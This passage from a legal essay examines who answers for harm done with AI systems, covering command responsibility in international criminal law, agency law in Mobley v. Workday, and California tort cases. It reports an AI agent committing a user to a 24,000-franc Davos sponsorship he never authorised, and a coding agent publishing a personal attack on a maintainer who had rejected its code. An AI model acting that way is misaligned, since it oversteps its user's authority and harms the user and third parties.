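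- he did not take every necessary and reasonable step open to him to stop or punish the crimes, or to report them to the authorities for prosecution.

Civilian superiors have a little more protection. The article quoted in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* requires prosecutors to show that a civilian superior who did not know of the crimes "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

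Effective control is the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, and rank alone does not establish it. According to Spadaro, judges consider factors such as whether the troops obeyed the commander's orders, whether he could discipline or replace them, and whether he could withdraw them from the fighting.

The ICC first ruled on these elements in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who commanded his party's army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. Some of these troops murdered, raped and pillaged before they left in March 2003. The trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, and in June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

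Bemba set up inquiries, addressed his troops, held a court-martial and wrote to the United Nations' representative. The trial judges thought these measures inadequate and meant mainly to protect his army's image. The appeal judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (ICC, 2018), found seven serious errors in their reasoning. One was that they had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country, where his investigators needed local help. A commander "cannot be blamed" for failing to do what he had no power to do. He may also weigh a measure's drawbacks against its benefits, and judges who convict him must identify a specific step he should have taken.

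Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* objects that the trial judges did consider Bemba's distance from his troops, and warns that the ruling could help remote commanders shirk their duties. Judging a commander only by the measures available to him seems fair when other people or events limit his means, but less so when he has limited them himself, for example by using a weapon that he cannot recall. In that case, prosecutors would do better to treat the decision to use the weapon as his failure, since he may be unable to act once it goes wrong.

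### The soldier's crime or the commander's failure

Suppose a soldier murders a prisoner on Monday, and his commander first hears of it on Tuesday and does nothing. If a court convicts the commander of murder for failing to punish the soldier, it convicts him of a crime he did not contribute to, because the murder happened before his failure.

According to Carmel O'Sullivan's *New court, same division* (2022), most international courts have nevertheless treated command responsibility as making the commander guilty of the subordinate's crime. Some judges and many scholars regard it as a separate offence, in which the commander answers only for neglecting his own duty. O'Sullivan thinks the first view is the better reading of present law but the second would make better law, because it would match the conviction to what the commander did wrong. One obstacle to adopting the second view is that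 neglect of duty is not among the crimes the ICC can try.

The judges in Bemba's case also disagreed about whether a commander's failure must have contributed to the crime. Because Article 28 refers to crimes committed "as a result of" his failure to exercise control properly, the trial judges required a causal link, but not proof that the crime would not have happened otherwise. One of them, Steiner (2016), in *Separate Opinion of Steiner*, developed a probability test that the two dissenting appeal judges adopted. They asked whether there was a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crime or changed how it happened, and they applied this test only to the duty to prevent. Judge Eboe-Osuji, who voted to acquit, seems to have required only a contribution that was more than negligible. The other two judges in the majority, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison (2018), in *Separate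 opinion*, required no causal link, partly because of cases like the Tuesday one.

The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose a commander fails to give an order that would prevent three in ten murders by his troops, and they then commit one. He would escape liability under the high-probability test, because the murder would probably have happened anyway. He might not escape under Eboe-Osuji's test, because a three-in-ten chance of preventing a murder is hardly negligible. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison would not ask whether the order would have prevented the murder. Their standard is based on control and also requires knowledge and a failure to act, while the other judges also require that the failure to prevent the crime contributed to it.

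### Help without control

Unlike command responsibility, aiding and abetting requires a substantial contribution to the crime but no authority over the people who commit it. The accomplice must also have known that he was helping.

Momčilo Perišić was chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav Army during the war in Bosnia. His army gave large-scale support to the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and killed thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. The trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that he had contributed substantially to these crimes and knew that his aid assisted them, according to the tribunal's summary of the appeal. They convicted him as an accomplice to these crimes, and as a commander for failing to punish subordinates for crimes around Zagreb.

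The appeal judges overturned both convictions in February 2013. For the Zagreb crimes, they found too little evidence that he had effective control over the perpetrators. For the other crimes, they required an accomplice's help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and held that his aid had gone to the general war effort, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*. An army can use the same shell lawfully or unlawfully, so the requirement protects a supplier who supports a war without wanting the crimes, but it also protects one who knows the army will use the next delivery unlawfully.

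In January 2014 a differently composed bench of the same tribunal had to choose between Perišić's case and earlier rulings that conflicted with it, as IRMCT's *Specific direction* records, and it rejected the specific direction requirement. Prosecutors asked the tribunal to reconsider Perišić's acquittal. His lawyers replied that the tribunal had no power to reopen a final judgment, and the acquittal stood. The court for Sierra Leone had meanwhile upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, for aiding crimes there.

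The ICC's rule on accomplices is narrower than the one the Yugoslavia tribunal ultimately upheld. Under the Rome Statute, an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so knowing that one is helping may not be enough.

### A contribution that gives control

Thomas Lubanga led an armed group in eastern Congo that used children under 15 as soldiers. In 2012 the ICC convicted him as a co-perpetrator, someone who commits a crime jointly with others. The judges required that two or more people share a plan that would result in a crime if carried out, and that the accused make an "essential contribution" to that plan (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Lubanga Decision Roundtable*, 2012). The ICC's appeal judges upheld the conviction in 2014 and described this contribution as one "with the resulting power to frustrate the commission of the crime". A person can make such a contribution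 while the group is still planning.

The German lawyer Claus Roxin developed this theory in the 1960s. It combines the two standards, because each participant shares control over the crime through his power to wreck it by refusing to do his part. Frankfurt's Black would not qualify, even if he could have stopped Jones, because he shared no plan with Jones and his power did not come from anything he contributed.

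A compulsory signature appears to satisfy the test for an essential contribution. If no strike can go ahead without an officer's approval, she can frustrate any strike by withholding it, however little thought she gives to the ones she approves. The contribution must be necessary but need not be substantive. Her signature would not meet the test if the army would pass a rejected target to other officers until one of them signed, because her refusal would not prevent the strike.

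Two judges doubted that the law requires an essential contribution. Adrian Fulford agreed that Lubanga was guilty but rejected the control theory, and in another ICC case that year Van den Wyngaert wrote that she saw no legal basis for the requirement. Without it, judges could treat an officer as a joint perpetrator even if her refusal would have changed nothing, provided they thought her signature contributed enough.

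An essential signature does not by itself make her guilty. According to a pre-trial ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, she must know that her role is essential and that she could frustrate the plan by refusing. Anyone whose signature is required probably knows both. But she must also have the intent and knowledge that the crime requires, and share a plan with at least one other person; an AI system does not count. Her signature is enough if she and a colleague agree to approve strikes on people they know to be civilians, even if she never chose a target, but not if she honestly believes that each target is lawful.

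### When an AI system picks the target

The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on AI target recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed", and who must answer for them. Suppose a system proposes a strike on a house because it has confused a teacher with a militant of the same name. A lieutenant approves the strike in ninety seconds, and it kills the teacher. The lieutenant's colonel brought the system into use and set the time limit, and an engineer from the company that made the system keeps it running.

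If the lieutenant saw in the file that the man was a civilian and signed anyway, she has committed a war crime, and the AI system makes little legal difference. The colonel is also responsible for it if he knew or should have known what she was doing and took no reasonable steps to stop or punish her. The engineer could be an accomplice if he knew what she was doing and kept helping, though at the ICC prosecutors would also have to prove that he meant to facilitate the crime.

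Convicting anyone is much harder if the lieutenant believed the system. Under the Rome Statute, an attack on civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional, and a person who mistakes a civilian for a fighter does not intend to attack a civilian. If the lieutenant committed no crime, there is no subordinate's crime for which the colonel could be responsible, the engineer assisted no crime, and there was no joint crime. The "should have known" standard can replace the colonel's knowledge of the lieutenant's crime, but not the intent that would make her act a crime. Crootof similarly concludes in *War Torts* that nobody is directly liable if nobody intended the violation or acted recklessly.

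The same would be true if a human analyst had confused the two men. Kevin Jon Heller uses the comparison with human mistakes to argue that critics overstate the "accountability gap" around autonomous weapons. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, attributes the gap to people's reduced control over such weapons. Heller's comparison works well for one mistake, but an AI system can make the same kind of mistake many times, and its users can measure how often.

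Suppose the colonel knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that 50 approved targets are all correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. He can be virtually certain that some strikes will hit the wrong person and still think each one is 90 per cent likely to be right. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison hold that a commander who is aware of a general risk does not thereby know of a crime. He must take only general measures, such as training and discipline, until he learns of a more specific risk or an established pattern. By that reasoning, the colonel's knowledge of the error rate does not amount to knowledge about the teacher.

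A different mental standard could change the outcome. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and under the Red Cross commentary that Spadaro cites, recklessness counts as wilful. A court that applied this standard could more easily convict an officer who approved strikes despite a known error rate of one in ten. The court would still have to decide what risk of error is unreasonable in war.

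### Treating the system as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, would hold the colonel responsible on different grounds. According to Spadaro, they argue that a person's control over an autonomous weapon resembles a commander's control over soldiers, because the person can direct the weapon, restrict it to an area or withdraw it. The weapon could then count as the colonel's subordinate, and he would be responsible for failing to stop it.

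Spadaro objects that commanders can also direct and withdraw weapons such as missiles, which are not considered subordinates. Soldiers have legal duties and can be trained to apply them with common sense, whereas a weapon is a tool. This seems right as a reading of Article 28, which refers to "forces". It is less persuasive as a reason never to change the rule, because preventing harm depends on whether the commander could have stopped the system, and a commander may be able to switch off software more reliably than restrain a frightened platoon.

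Punishment is a second obstacle. A commander must punish subordinates who commit crimes or refer them for prosecution, and he can do neither with a machine. Spadaro takes effective control to mean the ability to carry out a commander's duties, so she concludes that he lacks it over a machine. In her view, reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly amounts to punishment, though Buchan and Tsagourias disagree. The objection is weaker against a rule that requires only prevention. Armies punish soldiers partly to prevent further crimes, and correcting a software fault may do that more directly.

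The machine's lack of intent is the most serious obstacle. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the weapon need only perform the outward act, such as striking a civilian. They compare the weapon to a soldier who escapes conviction because of a mental disorder, but whose superior can still be guilty of failing to prevent the act. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, while a machine never has a guilty mind. If the outward act were enough, a commander could be held responsible for a killing that would have been an innocent mistake if a soldier had done it.

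The colonel may also lack knowledge himself, at least at first. Spadaro accepts that a weapon's first malfunction might not be anyone's crime, but the malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice. If they keep using the weapon, they may have the knowledge they previously lacked, and the superior may have to withdraw it until somebody corrects the fault. Notice should count for more with software than with soldiers, because one soldier's crime reveals little about the rest of the army, while a system that has confused two men of the same name will probably do it again wherever the army uses it. The colonel will learn this only if somebody investigates the strikes afterwards. If the army never investigates, prosecutors would have to rely on what its commanders should have known.

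### Changing the rule

States could extend command responsibility to machines by amending the Rome Statute or adopting a new treaty. Spadaro opposes this because it could make whoever was nominally in control liable in every case, contrary to the principle that nobody should be punished without fault. Crootof also thinks it unjust to convict commanders for actions they could neither predict nor punish. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, partly answers these objections by arguing that people who authorise an unpredictable system remain culpable for that decision. On this view, the colonel's own fault was deploying the system carelessly before the strike, and a conviction for deliberately killing a civilian would misdescribe it. O'Sullivan's separate offence would describe it better if states widened it to cover harm done by a weapon when no subordinate has committed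 a crime.

Other proposals aim to ensure that somebody has the knowledge and the means to act. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control and argues that commanders need to understand how their weapons work. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* would divide oversight between designers who set a system's basic logic, commanders who set the limits of a mission, and field supervisors who can override the system. This division would make it easier to find out who failed, but it would not establish criminal intent if nobody had it.

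Spadaro also prefers to keep a person in sufficient control of the weapon and directly responsible for wrongs committed with it, so that the ordinary rules apply to that person's superiors. For cases that remain outside criminal law, James Kraska has proposed a broader "command accountability" that includes administrative measures. An army could then remove the colonel from command for setting a ninety-second limit on decisions to kill, without proving that he or the lieutenant had committed a war crime.

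## Agency law and the right of control

A court can convict a commander of a crime by his troops only if it finds that he at least should have known about it. Civil courts require much less to hold an employer liable. Under vicarious liability, a delivery company owes compensation if its driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, even if the company could not have known he would. Agency law determines who counts as an employer for this purpose.

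The usual American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Section 1.01, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a relationship with four elements:

- the principal shows that she agrees to the arrangement;
- the agent is to act on her behalf;
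- the agent is to act subject to her control;
- the agent agrees to do so.

Many agents are not employees. A lawyer who negotiates a settlement is the client's agent, although the client does not direct how she argues. Under Section 7.07, an agent is an employee if the principal "controls or has the right to control" the "manner and means" of the work. The employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An employee acts outside that scope when pursuing an independent course of conduct that is not intended to serve any purpose of the employer, such as taking the employer's van to visit a friend in another town.

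The words "or has the right to control" make this a control-based standard. According to the Restatement's comments, which Chang (2026) quotes at length in *Algorithm as Agent*, a principal's failure to use the right of control "does not eliminate it", and all employers keep such a right, "however infrequently exercised". Formal control is therefore enough, even if the employer did nothing to shape the act.

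### Why an employer pays for an act it did not shape

The employer profits from the driver's work, so it seems fair for it to bear the losses too. Dalley bases an account of the whole field on this idea in *A Theory of Agency Law* and calls it "cost-benefit internalization". The employer also chooses the driver and can dismiss him, so it has more influence over the risk than the cyclist does.

A contribution-based rule would also reward employers for staying uninvolved in how their employees work. Suppose that a crash causes $100,000 of harm, that each driver has a 2 per cent chance of causing one in a year, and that $500 of training would halve that chance. Training then prevents $1,000 of expected harm per driver. A company that must pay for every crash will train its drivers, because it saves $500 on each. A company that paid only when it had influenced how a driver worked would do better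 not to train or supervise him, since training would cost money and give anyone he injured grounds to sue the company.

These reasons apply to the business, not to its middle managers. A manager is not vicariously liable for the people she supervises, because they work for the employer, who holds the right of control that matters in agency law. If the benefits officer had junior staff, the benefits agency would be liable for their carelessness, and she would be liable only if she had been careless too.

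A business can avoid this liability by hiring an independent contractor, who agrees to deliver a result and chooses how to produce it. One contract, quoted in DC Courts' *United House of Prayer v. DDOT* (2022), is meant to create this relationship by giving the worker the right to choose "the method, details, and means" of the work. The hirer keeps supervision and control over the results, including the right to inspect and make suggestions. Courts look at the actual relationship, so the contract's label does not settle whether the worker is an independent contractor. A hirer can still be liable for its own carelessness, and special rules cover injuries to a contractor's workers.

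The benefits officer has much the same power over the AI system as this hirer has over the worker. She can inspect and reject each draft, but she cannot control how the system reads a file. If the system were a human contractor, that power would probably not make anyone vicariously liable for its mistakes. The agency head, who can order the system to give more weight to a claimant's own doctor, has control closer to an employer's.

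### Mobley v. Workday

Since 2017 Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, a human-resources company. He says every application failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. The federal statutes he relied on apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer.

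Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She held that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants. On Mobley's account, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

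Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and drops everyone over forty. The company that made the spreadsheet would not be an agent, because its product plays no part in the hiring decision.

She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor were liable as an agent, Lin concluded, apparently nobody would be. The lieutenant who honestly believed an AI system's target recommendation left a similar gap in criminal law. (Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself intended to discriminate. What remained was the claim that its tools have a discriminatory effect, which does not require intent.)

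In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, so that they could join the age claim. Workday had argued that it makes no recommendations, because its software cannot reject anyone unless the employer takes some part. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that software can participate in a decision without rejecting people automatically. One Workday tool rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as strong, good, fair or low, and telling an employer that the match is "low" could count as participating. Applicants cannot join if the software screened them only by criteria the employer had chosen. Workday said that its customers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, a figure that counts applications rather than people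 who qualify to join.

In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law as well. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she rejected this argument because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs' allegation of Workday's "material participation" in the decisions was sufficient.

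In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim because an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The parties were still gathering evidence, and no court had decided whether the tools discriminate. The plaintiffs will have to prove discrimination without Workday's own bias-testing data, because another judge ruled in May that attorney-client privilege protects those data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, 2026).

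### Chang's "functional control inversion"

Lin's 2024 order does not cite the Restatement. Chang argues that the Restatement nevertheless provides its real foundation. This matters because a federal employment commission had supported Mobley's theory, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to such bodies when a statute is ambiguous. Chang wants to show that Workday can be an agent whatever the commission thinks. The argument runs as follows:

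1. Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, covers "any agent" of an employer but does not define "agent".
2. The Supreme Court held in a 1992 case, *Nationwide v. Darden*, that undefined terms of this kind keep their common-law meaning. Section 1.01 of the Restatement supplies that meaning.
3. An employer that signs a contract with Workday agrees to have it screen applicants on the employer's behalf, and Workday agrees by doing so. This satisfies every element except control.
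4. Control seems to be missing, because the employer can neither inspect Workday's decision rules nor supervise the software as it runs.
5. But an unused right of control is enough, and an agent may exercise professional judgment that the principal has no right to direct. The employer can end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions.
6. Workday is therefore an agent, and Title VII makes it directly liable.

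Chang calls this arrangement "functional control inversion." The employer keeps the right of control but has handed over the actual screening. Chang limits the argument to vendors whose products significantly influence the decision. The table shows how that limit applies to five products.

| Product | Can the employer cancel, reconfigure or override it? | Who decides in practice? | Is the vendor an agent? |
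|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that sorts applicants by date of birth | Yes | Employer | No |
| Database of candidates without scores | Yes | Employer | No |
| AI recommendations that recruiters weigh against other evidence | Yes | Employer | No |
| AI recommendations that recruiters almost never override | Yes | Vendor | Yes |
| Software that rejects applicants before anyone reads the file | Yes | Vendor | Yes |

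The vendor's substantive contribution explains why only the last two vendors are agents. The employer's control cannot explain it, because the employer has the powers in premise 5 over all five products. Lin's reasoning supports this reading, because she counted the *lack* of tight control by Workday's customers as a reason to hold Workday liable. An earlier case had held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these statutes, partly because an employer who has to pay will soon correct its supervisors. Workday's customers lack that control over Workday, so making only the customers pay might not change its software.

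Chang cites California's 2025 employment regulations as confirmation. As Chang quotes them, they define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf to exercise a function that employers traditionally exercise, including through an automated system. This definition does not mention control, which is the hardest element for Chang to establish.

Control plays a small part in the argument. A university's grades influence who gets hired, but the university is not an employer's agent, because employers have no power over its grading. Even without this point about control, the fact that the university doesn't grade on an employer's behalf would be enough to show that it isn't an agent.

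Premise 5 is also weaker than it looks. Customers can usually cancel a contract and inspect the results even when they have hired a builder rather than an agent. The comments about unused rights don't apply to an employer that has no right to see Workday's scoring rules, let alone rewrite them, because that employer has no right to control the manner and means of the work. Section 1.01 may require less control than that, and Chang cites a federal appeals court that called the necessary level "minimal". But Mobley's case falls under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, whose model jury instruction *4.4 Agent and Principal* defines every agent as someone subject to control, or a right to control, over "the manner and means". That definition might favor Workday. Lin's own test avoids the problem because it depends on what function the employer delegated.

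The fourth row raises a further difficulty, because Chang's test makes the vendor's liability depend on conduct it does not control. If two employers buy identical software but only one has recruiters who read the applications, the vendor is an agent only of the employer whose recruiters do not read them. Mobley would also need to show what the recruiters did, and a low override rate alone would not prove rubber-stamping. Lin's certification order avoids this question for now, because it does not treat the weight each employer gave the recommendations as an obstacle to a joint case.

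Mobley's case is therefore better evidence for a contribution-based standard than its agency-law vocabulary suggests. Workday may be liable because its software helped decide who got an interview. Its customers may be liable at the same time, because an employer cannot escape the discrimination statutes by delegating its hiring.

### Whether an AI system can itself be an agent

In Lin's order, the agent is Workday, a company that can be sued and pay damages. Treating the software itself as the agent would go further, and a comment in the Restatement rejects this on the ground that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them.

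The reasons for vicarious liability apply quite well to someone who uses an AI agent, because the user benefits from the system, chooses it and can stop using it. But an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that its employee committed, and software has no legal duties to breach. If the benefits system misreads a measurement and every human involved took reasonable care, the agency has no employee's wrong to answer for. A court could fill this gap by asking whether a human who made the same mistake would have been careless, but that would extend agency law.

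Scholars disagree about how far the comparison with human agents helps. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds it useful for identifying problems. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user needs to know which methods the agent may use, when it should ask permission and whether it may delegate to other agents. People who employ human agents have long faced the same questions. Kolt is less hopeful about the usual solutions, which are to give agents incentives, monitor them and penalise disloyalty. These may work poorly on systems that act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons people cannot interpret.

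Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), compare the legal idea of an agent with the one in computer science. Both fields deal with incomplete instructions. A human agent has implied authority to do what the principal would evidently want, and AI researchers try to build systems that make similar inferences. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have given too little attention to two other concerns of agency law, the agent's loyalty and the position of third parties who deal with the agent.

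The objection in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) also centres on loyalty. An AI agent supposedly acts for its user, but its developer has a persistent and largely hidden influence over its behaviour. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" and argues that present agency law cannot deal with them adequately. For example, if a developer had trained a shopping agent to favour certain sellers, the user could give it every instruction and still not get a loyal agent. Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it.

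The closest existing rule may be the one for lent employees. When a firm lends a worker to another firm and the worker injures someone, courts typically ask whether the first firm controlled the acts that caused the injury or kept a right to control them, as the opinion in *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* explains. This rule is an awkward fit for the developer of an AI agent that makes purchases. The user has formal control of each purchase, and the developer may have no right to direct it, but the developer's training contributes substantively to every purchase the agent makes.

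### The Davos sponsorship

In March 2026 the New York Times reported on Sebastian Heyneman, who had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

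If the agent had been a human assistant, the first issue would be whether the agreement bound Heyneman. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants. Few assistants could reasonably believe that a request for meetings covered a payment of this size. Apparent authority could still bind Heyneman if the businessman reasonably believed that the assistant could make the agreement on Heyneman's behalf, but that belief would have to be traceable to something Heyneman himself had said or done, not just to the assistant's assurances.

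Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the case to develop a framework for tort liability that distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step, and ordinary rules on defective products apply. In *collaborative planning*, either the person sets a goal and the system chooses the means, or the system gives advice and the person acts on it. In *autonomous drift*, the system pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Because a single task can move from one kind to another, courts would use a log of the interaction to classify the step that caused the harm.

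Yao classifies the sponsorship as collaborative planning. Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose how to pursue it, including this unauthorised step. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, so Heyneman would not normally be responsible for the method. The developer or deployer might be, if it let the agent negotiate without a spending limit or a requirement to confirm major commitments. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to make contracts.

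This result seems fair, but the contractor comparison does not quite support it. The legal test is whether the hirer has the *right* to control the manner and means of the work, but Yao applies it by asking whether Heyneman *used* that control. Heyneman could presumably have told the agent whom to contact, what to offer and when to stop. Under the Restatement's test, that makes him look more like an employer who left an employee unsupervised than someone who hired a contractor. Yao reaches a different answer by looking at who shaped the harmful step, which is a test of contribution.

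A user could exploit that approach by giving as few instructions as possible. In another of Yao's cases, from February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had given it wide freedom to write code and blog, used minimal prompts and not reviewed the post. Yao addresses this problem by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs, so a lack of oversight counts against him.

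Yao's main practical proposal is that agents should describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. Yao accepts that users may get used to approving such requests without reading them. This may have happened to the users who approve 97 per cent of a coding agent's requests. Confirmation requests should work better if they are rare, and Heyneman would probably have noticed one to spend 24,000 francs.

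### Company officers and controlling shareholders

Vicarious liability usually costs a business money. American law sometimes goes further and holds individuals responsible because of their power within a company.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. He had been fined $50 on each of five counts. Inspectors had found signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and more when they returned some months later. Park had delegated sanitation to others. He testified that after the first inspection he asked about the problem and learned that a vice-president was dealing with it. The prosecution had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to prove that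 he intended the violation or took part in it.

Under this rule, a corporate officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park also had reason to doubt his subordinates, because inspectors had warned him in 1970 about another warehouse. If a similar statute covered wrongful refusals of benefits, the agency head could be guilty without having opened a file, especially if she had heard earlier complaints about the system. The officer reviewing the file would have a good argument that she was powerless to find a misread measurement on page 340 in two and a half minutes.

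Securities law has a civil version of this rule. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a person who controls a company that commits securities fraud is liable along with it, unless he acted in good faith and did not induce the fraud. Federal appeals courts disagree about what investors must prove. The Second and Third Circuits require proof that the controlling person also culpably participated in the fraud. The Ninth Circuit and several others require investors to prove only control, and the controlling person must then prove good faith.

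Suppose a majority shareholder could have replaced the board of a fraudulent company but never attended a meeting. The Second Circuit's rule would probably protect him unless the investors found evidence that he was involved. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, he would have the burden of justifying his conduct. The burden of proof matters because the controller usually has the evidence of how he behaved. Similarly, a benefits claimant could easily show that the agency head had the power to switch the system off, but only the agency would have records of what she knew and did about its errors.

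## Tort law on control and contribution

When a company hires an independent contractor but keeps some say over the job, and one of the contractor's workers gets hurt, California's Supreme Court requires the worker to prove both control and contribution before the company has to pay. The court has defined both terms with unusual care, and the question it faced resembles the one dividing the appeals courts on securities fraud.

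### The crane on the overpass

Paul Hooker operated a crane for a contractor building an overpass for the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans). The overpass was 25 feet wide, and the crane took up 18 feet of it when its outriggers, the arms that keep it steady, were extended. Hooker therefore retracted them whenever a vehicle had to pass. One day he retracted them and left the crane. When he came back, he swung the boom without extending them again, and the crane tipped over and killed him.

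Caltrans had considerable control. Its manual made it responsible for getting the contractor to obey safety laws, and its engineer could shut the project down. Its senior on-site representative had seen crane operators retract the outriggers and knew that this could make a crane unstable, but nobody at Caltrans had told the operators to retract them. Hooker's widow sued, and her lawyer conceded in court that Caltrans had permitted but not directed the traffic on the overpass.

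In *Hooker v. Department of Transportation*, Justice Brown (2002) held for the majority that a hirer is not liable to a contractor's employee merely because it retained control over safety. The hirer must have exercised that control in a way that "affirmatively contributed" to the injury. The plaintiff lost because Caltrans's staff had, at most, known about a dangerous practice and failed to use their authority to stop it.

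Justice Werdegar dissented. Hooker kept retracting the outriggers because Caltrans let vehicles use the overpass and drove its own across it. Werdegar would have let a jury decide whether this made Caltrans partly to blame, perhaps for only a small share. She also thought the majority's distinction was unclear. The majority accepted that a hirer can be liable for promising a safety measure and carelessly failing to provide it. Werdegar asked why a promise to use control should count when a contract that reserves control does not, since either could lead workers to expect the hirer to step in.

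### The live circuit at Qualcomm

In the second case, the technology company Qualcomm hired an electrical firm, TransPower, to inspect equipment on its San Diego campus. TransPower's president, Frank Sharghi, brought along a parts specialist named Sandoval. Qualcomm's employees cut the power to the one circuit TransPower was going to inspect. They left the others live behind bolted covers, reminded the team that some circuits were live, and then left. Sharghi then had a worker remove the cover from a live circuit next to the dead one, because he wanted photographs for an unrelated job. He told no one that he was exposing it. Sandoval went round the back with a metal tape measure and apparently tried to measure the wrong circuit. The electricity set him on fire, and he suffered third-degree burns over about a third of his body.

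A jury awarded Sandoval more than $7 million, assigning 46 per cent of the fault to Qualcomm, 45 per cent to TransPower and 9 per cent to Sandoval himself. The trial judge thought this division improper and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court then held that Qualcomm had owed Sandoval no duty, so it did not have to pay.

Lower courts had found the *Hooker* test confusing. Justice Cuéllar (2021), in *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, therefore defined its three elements:

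- *Retained control* is authority over how the contractor does the work it has agreed to do. Using the authority must be enough to limit the contractor's freedom to work in its own way.
- *Actual exercise* means that the hirer really did influence how the contractor worked, for example by giving directions, taking part, or leading the contractor to rely on it.
- *Affirmative contribution* means that this influence added something of its own to the injury. If the contractor's conduct was the immediate cause, the hirer must have induced that conduct, and failing to prevent it is not enough.

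Affirmative contribution differs from ordinary causation. A hirer who carelessly picks an incompetent contractor may be a substantial cause of the accident that follows, but Cuéllar treats the hirer's fault as derived from the contractor's, so it does not count as an affirmative contribution. An affirmative contribution can be small, and it can be an omission. In one earlier case, a hirer had forbidden its contractor to put up road barricades and then failed to put one up itself, which could be an affirmative contribution even though the hirer was doing nothing when the accident happened.

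Sandoval relied on four things that Qualcomm had done or could have done, and each lacked at least one element.

| Qualcomm's conduct | What was missing |
|---|---|
| It cut the power to one circuit. | Retained control, because this was never part of TransPower's job |
| It kept the other circuits live. | Retained control, because TransPower could easily work around them |
| It may have had authority to require warnings, barriers or protective suits, but did not use it. | Actual exercise |
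| It left the covers bolted on. | Affirmative contribution, because this did not induce Sharghi to remove one |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

If an AI system is like the contractor, its deployer, here the benefits agency, is like the hirer. The agency gives the system work and keeps some authority over it, which the officer exercises on the agency's behalf.

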